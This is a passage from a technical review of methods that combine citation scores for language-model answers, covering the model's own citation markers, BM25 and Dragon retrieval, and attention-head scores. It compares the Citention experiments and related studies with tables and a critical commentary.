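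Vogt and Cottrell describe the general problem as a "dark horse", a system that is unusually accurate on some items but not on most. A weighted sum can't exploit that accuracy, because the system's weight has to stay low for all the other items. Such cases are common, since in 47% of their pairs of systems, neither was better than the other on more than 70% of the queries.

To measure how much fixed weights lower retrieval scores, Bruch and colleagues let an oracle choose the best weight for each query. The scores below are NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top.

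| Dataset | Better single method | Sum with a fixed weight | Sum with the best weight per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web search) | 0.441 | 0.454 | 0.547 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop questions) | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.767 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.698 | 0.753 | 0.796 |

On MS MARCO and HotpotQA, the fixed weight achieved at most a fifth of the oracle's gain, though no real system could match an oracle that uses the labels.

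Buchmann and Gurevych's weights can differ between datasets but not between questions in the same dataset. This is a limitation for NeoQA, which mixes two-hop and time-span questions, and would matter more in a product that receives every kind of question. *DAT* (2025) proposes setting the weight separately for each query in ordinary search. A citation system could do the same using clues available before it cites anything, for example by giving BM25 less weight when the answer is just "yes". Buchmann and Gurevych leave such methods to future work and describe their weighted average as a lower bound on what combining scores can achieve.

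## Experiments that combine citation scores

Buchmann and Gurevych built a framework called Citention to test whether combining citation scores finds more evidence. When they added BM25 and Dragon scores to a model's own citation markers, the combination found more evidence on CiteControl than the markers alone for all six models they tried, and more than Dragon alone for five. On longer answers, the combination often did worse than Dragon.

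### Markers plus retrieval

The experiments used six open models, three Llama and three Qwen3. The weights were fitted separately for each model and dataset, on training questions from that dataset. NeoQA has no training questions, so its 264 development questions were used instead. As in the earlier tests, the scores are filtered recall, and each method could cite one more document than was needed to answer the question.

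In the table, the sum adds the scores of the markers, BM25, and Dragon, and "best single" is whichever of the three scored highest alone.

| Model | Average of four datasets: markers | Average: Dragon | Average: sum | MuSiQue: best single | MuSiQue: sum | NeoQA: best single | NeoQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2 | 85.1 | 84.1 | 71.3 | 67.1 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 85.0 | 90.8 | 71.8 | 77.2 | 75.6 | 86.0 |
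| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9 | 85.2 | 89.8 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.1 | 86.2 | 88.3 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8 | 85.9 | 93.2 | 74.5 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3 | 85.5 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 84.6 | 81.4 | 90.8 |

The averages understate how much the sum helps on hard questions, because Dragon already scores close to 100 on RepliQA and BoolQ-M, where one document is enough. On MuSiQue and NeoQA, the sum beat the best single method by 8 to 10 points with the two larger Qwen models and by 3.5 to 10.4 points with the two larger Llama models.

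Compared with the best single method, summing the scores helps most when the model already cites well. This fits the condition that the members of an ensemble must be accurate as well as different. Llama-3.2-1B's markers found only 14.1% of the evidence on MuSiQue and 8.6% on NeoQA, so they could add little to the sum. Weak models do gain the most over their own markers, but switching to Dragon alone would have produced nearly all of that gain.

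That model also serves as a rough control, because its markers are so poor that adding them to BM25 and Dragon is close to combining the two retrievers alone. On both datasets, the sum scored below the better of the two retrievers. So the gains with larger models probably come from adding markers to retrieval, not from adding one retriever to another. Testing the two retrievers together without the markers would have settled this, but Buchmann and Gurevych don't report such a test.

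With Llama-3.2-1B, Dragon scored 100 on BoolQ-M and the weighted sum scored 98.5. Giving the other methods a weight of zero would have reproduced Dragon's ranking exactly, so the lower score must come from the fitted weights, which the linear fit doesn't directly optimize for recall. To guard against this, a developer can compare the sum with each method in it on held-out questions and keep whichever does best.

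GPT-5.2 is better at citing than any of the six models. Its markers alone averaged 95.2 on the same four datasets, slightly above the best ensemble. The comparison is loose, since each model's score covers only the questions it answered correctly, but it suggests that switching to a better model can improve citations as much as combining scores. Nobody has shown how much an ensemble would add to GPT-5.2.

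### How much of the gain comes from citing more

Ranking by the summed score always produces a full list of citations, while models often stop citing too soon. Part of the summed score's lead over the models' citation markers could therefore come from having more citations, regardless of their quality.

Dragon also fills its list, so this can't explain why the sum scores higher than Dragon. With Qwen3-32B on MuSiQue, the sum scores 84.6 and Dragon scores 73.8 with the same number of citations, so the markers clearly add something to retrieval.

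The published error counts allow only an estimate of how much retrieval adds to the markers. In the MuSiQue questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly but with evidence missing, it wrote an average of 1.2 fewer citations than needed. The list has room for one more than needed, so about 2.2 places remain to be filled from roughly 18 uncited documents. Random picks would find any given missing document about 12% of the time and raise recall by about 3 points, from 76 to 79. Recall with the sum reached 84.6, so the retrievers' picks must have been far better than chance.

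A more informative experiment would compare the ensemble with Qwen3-32B when the prompt tells it to cite one more document than seems necessary. The model might then find much of the missing evidence. This would use a few extra tokens and require no weights, retriever or access to probabilities. Without this comparison, the results show only that the ensemble beats a model that was not asked to cite more.

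Filling the list also adds wrong citations. Buchmann and Gurevych don't report the ensemble's precision, but it can be estimated from the length of the list. MuSiQue questions need 2.4 documents on average, so the list has 3.4 on average. With a recall of 84.6%, about two of these are right and 1.4 are wrong, so the precision is about 60%. Even on the questions where the model missed evidence, 89% of its own citations were right.

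Adding citations doesn't have to lower precision this much. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, matched sentences in clinicians' answers to the hospital notes that support them. They ran GPT-5.2 five times and kept the links that appeared in enough runs. Lowering the requirement from four runs to three raised recall by 4.2 points and lowered precision by only 2.4. The development set had just 20 cases, but the method shows another way to cite more, by adding only links that the model proposes repeatedly.

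The ensemble also used information that a working system wouldn't have. Buchmann and Gurevych took the number of citations from the answer key and fitted the weights on labelled questions of the same kind. A developer could label a few hundred examples to fit the weights, but still wouldn't know how many documents to cite for a new question.

### Longer answers

Buchmann and Gurevych also tried the ensemble on QASPER's questions about research papers and on GovReport's summaries of government reports, always citing two passages per statement. These answers have no complete evidence labels, so they used a support judge to check whether the two passages together backed the statement. The judge was MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, for QASPER and TRUE for GovReport. The table shows the percentage of statements that passed.

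| Model | QASPER: markers | BM25 | Dragon | Sum | GovReport: markers | BM25 | Dragon | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 34.5 | 40.8 | 37.0 | 7.1 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3 | 52.7 | 62.5 | 59.1 | 59.0 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 61.5 | 65.1 | 57.2 | 43.1 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.0 | 49.2 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 24.1 | 51.6 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
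| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 63.3 | 67.2 | 43.6 | 55.0 | 59.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 60.6 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 54.2 |

On QASPER, the sum scored below its best member with four of the six models. With Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 8 points below Dragon and also below BM25. On GovReport, it usually beat its best member, but never by more than 2.5 points. Averaged over both datasets, it scored below Dragon with four models (for example, 71.3 against 74.1 with Llama-3.3-70B) and beat every member only with the two larger Qwen models.

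The oracle improvement bound, the most that the better of two methods could gain from the other, helps explain the GovReport results. The highest bound for any pair of methods was considerably lower on GovReport than on every other dataset except RepliQA, where all methods were already close to perfect. On GovReport, the methods mostly succeed and fail on the same summary sentences, so adding their scores can help only a little.

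On QASPER the bounds were higher, so combining the methods could have helped more. Buchmann and Gurevych attribute the poor results to fixed weights. QASPER mixes yes/no, quoted and reworded answers, and the best method differs between them. This explains why the sum missed much of the possible gain, but not why it scored below Dragon, because putting all the weight on Dragon is also a fixed weighting. As on BoolQ-M, the fitted weights seem to have been poor.

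A high bound for some pair of methods also doesn't mean that combining methods can beat the best single method. On BoolQ-M, Dragon found every needed document for all six models, so no partner could improve it, and every pair that includes Dragon has a bound of zero. BoolQ-M's highest bound was still well above GovReport's, so it must come from two weaker methods. Combining those would gain a developer nothing over running Dragon alone. The bounds for pairs that contain the best single method are therefore more useful to a developer.

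Buchmann and Gurevych fitted new weights for the sum on judge scores from QASPER and GovReport, so their experiments don't show whether weights learned on one kind of question work on another. Their term "transfer setting" describes only the attention-based methods below.

### Scores from the model's attention

Citention also includes a third source of scores, the model's attention. When a model processes a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far and takes more information from those with more weight. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and some of them consistently give high weight to the text the model is using.

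For a head d, an answer r and a document s, the score is

score(d, r, s) = (1 / |r|) × Σᵢ Σⱼ attention(d, i, j)

where i runs over the answer's tokens, j runs over the document's tokens and |r| is the number of answer tokens. Suppose the answer has two tokens, and a head puts 0.5 of its attention on document 4 while processing one and 0.3 while processing the other. Document 4 then scores 0.4. If document 2 gets 0.1 from each token, it scores 0.1. This is an advantage over markers, which would give document 2 a score of 0 unless the model had cited it.

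A weighted average over the heads then gives each document one score. Buchmann and Gurevych tested three ways to set the weights:

- **ICR** weights all heads equally and needs no training.
- **QR** uses only the heads that gave the highest scores to the needed documents on 150 labelled questions. It keeps 16 heads for models of up to 8 billion parameters and 32 for larger ones.
- **AT2** learns a weight for every head. In training, it deletes documents at random, records how the probability of the original answer changes, and adjusts the weights until the scores track those changes.

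AT2 needs no evidence labels, but it is trained to identify what influenced the answer rather than what supports it. QR targets support directly. Both did better than ICR in almost every test, so most heads evidently carry little information about citations.

The model already computes the attention values for these scores as it writes the answer, but fast implementations don't expose them. The quickest way to get them is to run the finished answer through the model once more. This takes less time than writing an answer token by token, but it requires an open model.

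Attention did best on longer answers. Averaged over QASPER and GovReport, QR beat Dragon by 5 to 7 points with every model and beat the models' own markers by 6 to 39 points. An answer of several sentences has many tokens that can each point to a source.

On CiteControl, Dragon had the higher average with every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Yes/no questions caused the worst failures. On BoolQ-M with Qwen3-8B, the model's own markers scored 99.8, while QR scored 44.1 and ICR scored 38.0. The answer "yes" has very few tokens whose attention can be measured. Buchmann and Gurevych also point out that only the retrievers saw the question. A system could probably add the attention from the question's tokens to the documents, so a fairer comparison might narrow the gap.

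Dragon and attention also tend to find different documents. With the two larger Qwen models on MuSiQue, attention brought the largest improvement at hop 0, the document that contains the answer, while Dragon was strongest on the earlier documents. In the coup example, attention would be better at finding the report of the coup, and Dragon at finding the document that names the capital.

### Why reasoning text gets in the way

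Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer. By the time the model writes "28 March 2004" in its answer, the date is probably already in its reasoning, so the model can copy it from there instead of from document 4. Since each attention head's weights add up to 1, any attention on the reasoning leaves less for the documents.

Buchmann and Gurevych therefore masked the reasoning from the answer's tokens during attention, which improved the attention-based citations. All their main results for Qwen use this masking.

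But masking means that the scores come from a pass in which the model reads its answer without the reasoning that produced it. They may point to documents that support the answer, but they no longer reflect what the model attended to while writing it, so they may be a poor guide to where the answer came from.

This might also help explain why attention worked better with Llama models, which wrote no reasoning in these tests, than with Qwen models. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that the difference comes from the models' architecture or pretraining. Testing Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off would help distinguish between these explanations.

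### All six scores together

The full ensemble sums the scores from the markers, BM25, Dragon, ICR, QR and AT2. The table compares it with QR alone and with the sum of only the marker and retrieval scores.

| Model | CiteControl: QR | Markers and retrieval | All six | Longer answers: QR | Markers and retrieval | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74.4 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 45.5 |
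| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 76.3 | 70.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 89.8 | 90.9 | 81.2 | 71.3 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 | 61.3 | 54.7 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 68.3 | 63.7 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.5 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 61.7 | 57.4 | 60.5 |

On CiteControl, adding attention raised the Llama models' scores by 1 to 3 points and left the Qwen models' scores unchanged or slightly lower. Qwen's losses come from NeoQA, where Qwen3-1.7B fell from 79.8 to 75.0. NeoQA provided the fewest questions for fitting the weights, and Qwen's attention scores were poor there, so the fitted weight on attention may have been too high. On MuSiQue, adding attention helped all six models.

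On longer answers, adding attention to the smaller sum improved results by 3 to 9 points, but QR alone beat the full ensemble by 0.5 to 1.5 points with every model. Someone who needs citations only for summaries or research questions could use only QR.

The full ensemble is the safest choice if one system has to handle both kinds of task. Averaged over all six datasets, it had the highest score with every model. With Qwen3-32B, which gained least over its own markers, the plain average rose from 78.2 to 82.7. (The paper's own overall averages, 76.8 and 81.3, are slightly lower, and they aren't the plain means of the six scores.)

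Buchmann and Gurevych write that the full ensemble beat the model's own markers in every case except Qwen3-32B on GovReport, but their results table shows the ensemble ahead there, 57.8 to 48.3. With Qwen3-32B, the ensemble scored lower than the markers on QASPER, 63.1 to 63.5. The two also tied at 99.9 on BoolQ-M. If the table is right, the text names the wrong dataset and reports the ensemble's largest gain with Qwen3-32B as its only loss.

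### Citations from a single attention head

A newer method gets much better results from attention by taking citations from a single attention head. *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, describes how to find the head that best tracks the model's sources.

The method finds the head using answers to 200 questions about long documents, half in English and half in Chinese. An embedding model pairs each clause of an answer with the source sentence closest to it in meaning. A head's score rises when its most-attended token is in that sentence, and drops when the head attends strongly to some sentence although the clause has no good match. Because the pairing depends on meaning, a head can score well on paraphrases, not just copied words.

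The model then answers normally, with no instruction to cite. For each clause, the method adds up the head's attention on each source sentence and computes

confidence = share of the top sentence − entropy / ln(number of sentences)

The entropy is high when the attention is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated. With four source sentences and attention of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the confidence is 0.7 − 0.68 = 0.02. With 0.25 on each, it is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The method cites nothing if the confidence is −0.7 or lower. Otherwise it cites the top sentence and any other that gets more than half as much attention. It can therefore cite two documents for one claim, and nobody has to set the number of citations in advance.

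The table shows average citation F1 on LongBench-Cite, with GPT-4o as the judge. Vector search matches each clause of the finished answer to source sentences. LongCite-8B is the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues trained to write citations.

| Model | Its own markers | Vector search | Single attention head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 65.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 67.5 | 85.3 |
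| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | not reported | 86.4 |

The single head beat both alternatives by at least 14 points. It also improved on LongCite-8B's own markers, so the trained model's attention contains information about sources that is missing from its markers. The method leaves the answer unchanged, whereas asking Llama-3.1-8B to cite lowered its answer quality by 14%.

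Some of the lead over vector search comes from leaving linking sentences uncited. The judge gives these sentences full recall when they have no citation, and a search that cites something for every clause loses that credit. But even without the entropy term, Qwen2.5-7B's F1 in the submission's experiments fell only to 78.9, still 13 points above vector search.

Averaging the top three, five or ten heads made the result steadily worse, down to 81.2. The loss is small, but along with QR's lead over the full ensemble on longer answers, it supports the conclusion that once one source of scores is good enough, adding weaker ones can make the results worse.

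The submission's results need independent confirmation. Its limitations section discusses merging LoRA adapters (small add-ons for adapting a model) and has nothing to do with citations. Evidently no one checked the text carefully, and the same may be true of the numbers. LongBench-Cite also has no yes/no category like BoolQ-M, where attention did worst in Buchmann and Gurevych's tests.

Other recent work suggests how attention might be used when answers are very short. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers made from language models, which pick one of several options without writing any text. They trained a small linear model to predict, from the attention on each passage, how far the probability of the chosen option would fall if that passage were deleted. On 3,279 questions with evidence marked by people, this method ranked the evidence better than AT2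 and BM25 when tested with Gemma-based classifiers, and it added only 2% to 7% to the running time.

Most of the improvement over AT2 came from also using the attention at the positions just before the final one. This fits the explanation that the attention from a single token such as "yes" contains too little information. Cheng and colleagues didn't test written answers or combine their scores with retrieval, so it is unknown whether their approach would fix the full ensemble's attention scores on BoolQ-M.

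### Other studies that combine scores

Few studies outside Citention combine citation methods and report each one separately. Those that do mostly find small gains, and one finds a loss.

Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, worked on the same hospital notes as Arvan and colleagues. They had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 link each answer sentence to the note sentences that support it, then added any pair whose sentence vectors were similar enough. Both the model calls and the similarity search ran after the answer was written, so this is post-hoc citation. The table shows the results on the 20 development cases.

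| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence vectors | 65.91 | 42.03 | 51.33 |
| Two language models | 88.41 | 88.41 | 88.41 |
| Both | 88.49 | 89.13 | 88.81 |

These percentages fit a total of 138 correct links, of which the language models found 122 and the combined system found 123, a gain of one link. The gain looks larger in the paper because it compares 88.81 with 83.39, the score of a different voting setup. On the test cases, the combined system scored 80.41, close to the 81.5 that *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports for the best competitor. The result suggests that vector search adds little when two strong models have already searched for evidence, at least in short notes where they can read every sentence.

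In a test from *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), combining word matching with sentence vectors was less accurate than using sentence vectors alone. The task was to match each sentence of an answer to one of the passages supplied for the question. Word matching put a correct passage first 77.5% of the time, sentence vectors 93.4%, and the two together 91.9%. The distractors were chosen to fool word matching by sharing many words with the sentence, so the test is a poor guide to word matching's usual accuracy. But it shows that a combined score can be less accurate when it gives weight to a method that is unreliable on the questions at hand, as BM25 is on BoolQ-M.

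CiteFix keeps the model's own number of citations, so citing more can't explain its gains. Adding the search score to the keyword score produced only about one more accurate answer in 50. Maheshwari and colleagues also found that the best method depended on the model, with the combined score working best for their Model A and trained BERTScore for Model B. Their combined score used only retrieval scores and ignored which documents the model had cited, so it doesn't test the combination that helped most on CiteControl.

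*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) reports that adding a search over small pieces of text substantially improved an attention-based method's text citations, but adding a search over whole pages made its image citations worse. A page can match a question well even when most of it is irrelevant.

A weighted sum may also be the wrong way to combine scores. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces what influenced a model's output, takes the highest score that any method gives a document. In the coup example, document 2's marker score of 0, which it got because the model failed to cite it, would no longer pull down a high score from the retriever. But if one method wrongly gave a document a high score, the combined score would always be high too, whereas in a sum with well-chosen weights, lower scores from the other methods could sometimes offset the mistake.

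Citation methods could also be combined by rank instead of by score. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) reports that reciprocal rank fusion consistently beat a weighted sum for combining rerankers, models that re-order the results of a biomedical search. Bruch and colleagues found the opposite on nine search datasets. The results probably differ because the rerankers' scores had very different ranges, while Bruch and colleagues had normalized theirs. Citention's sum has no normalizing step, so rank fusion would be a simple way to test whether the losses on QASPER come from combining citation methods at all or only from the way Citention weights them.
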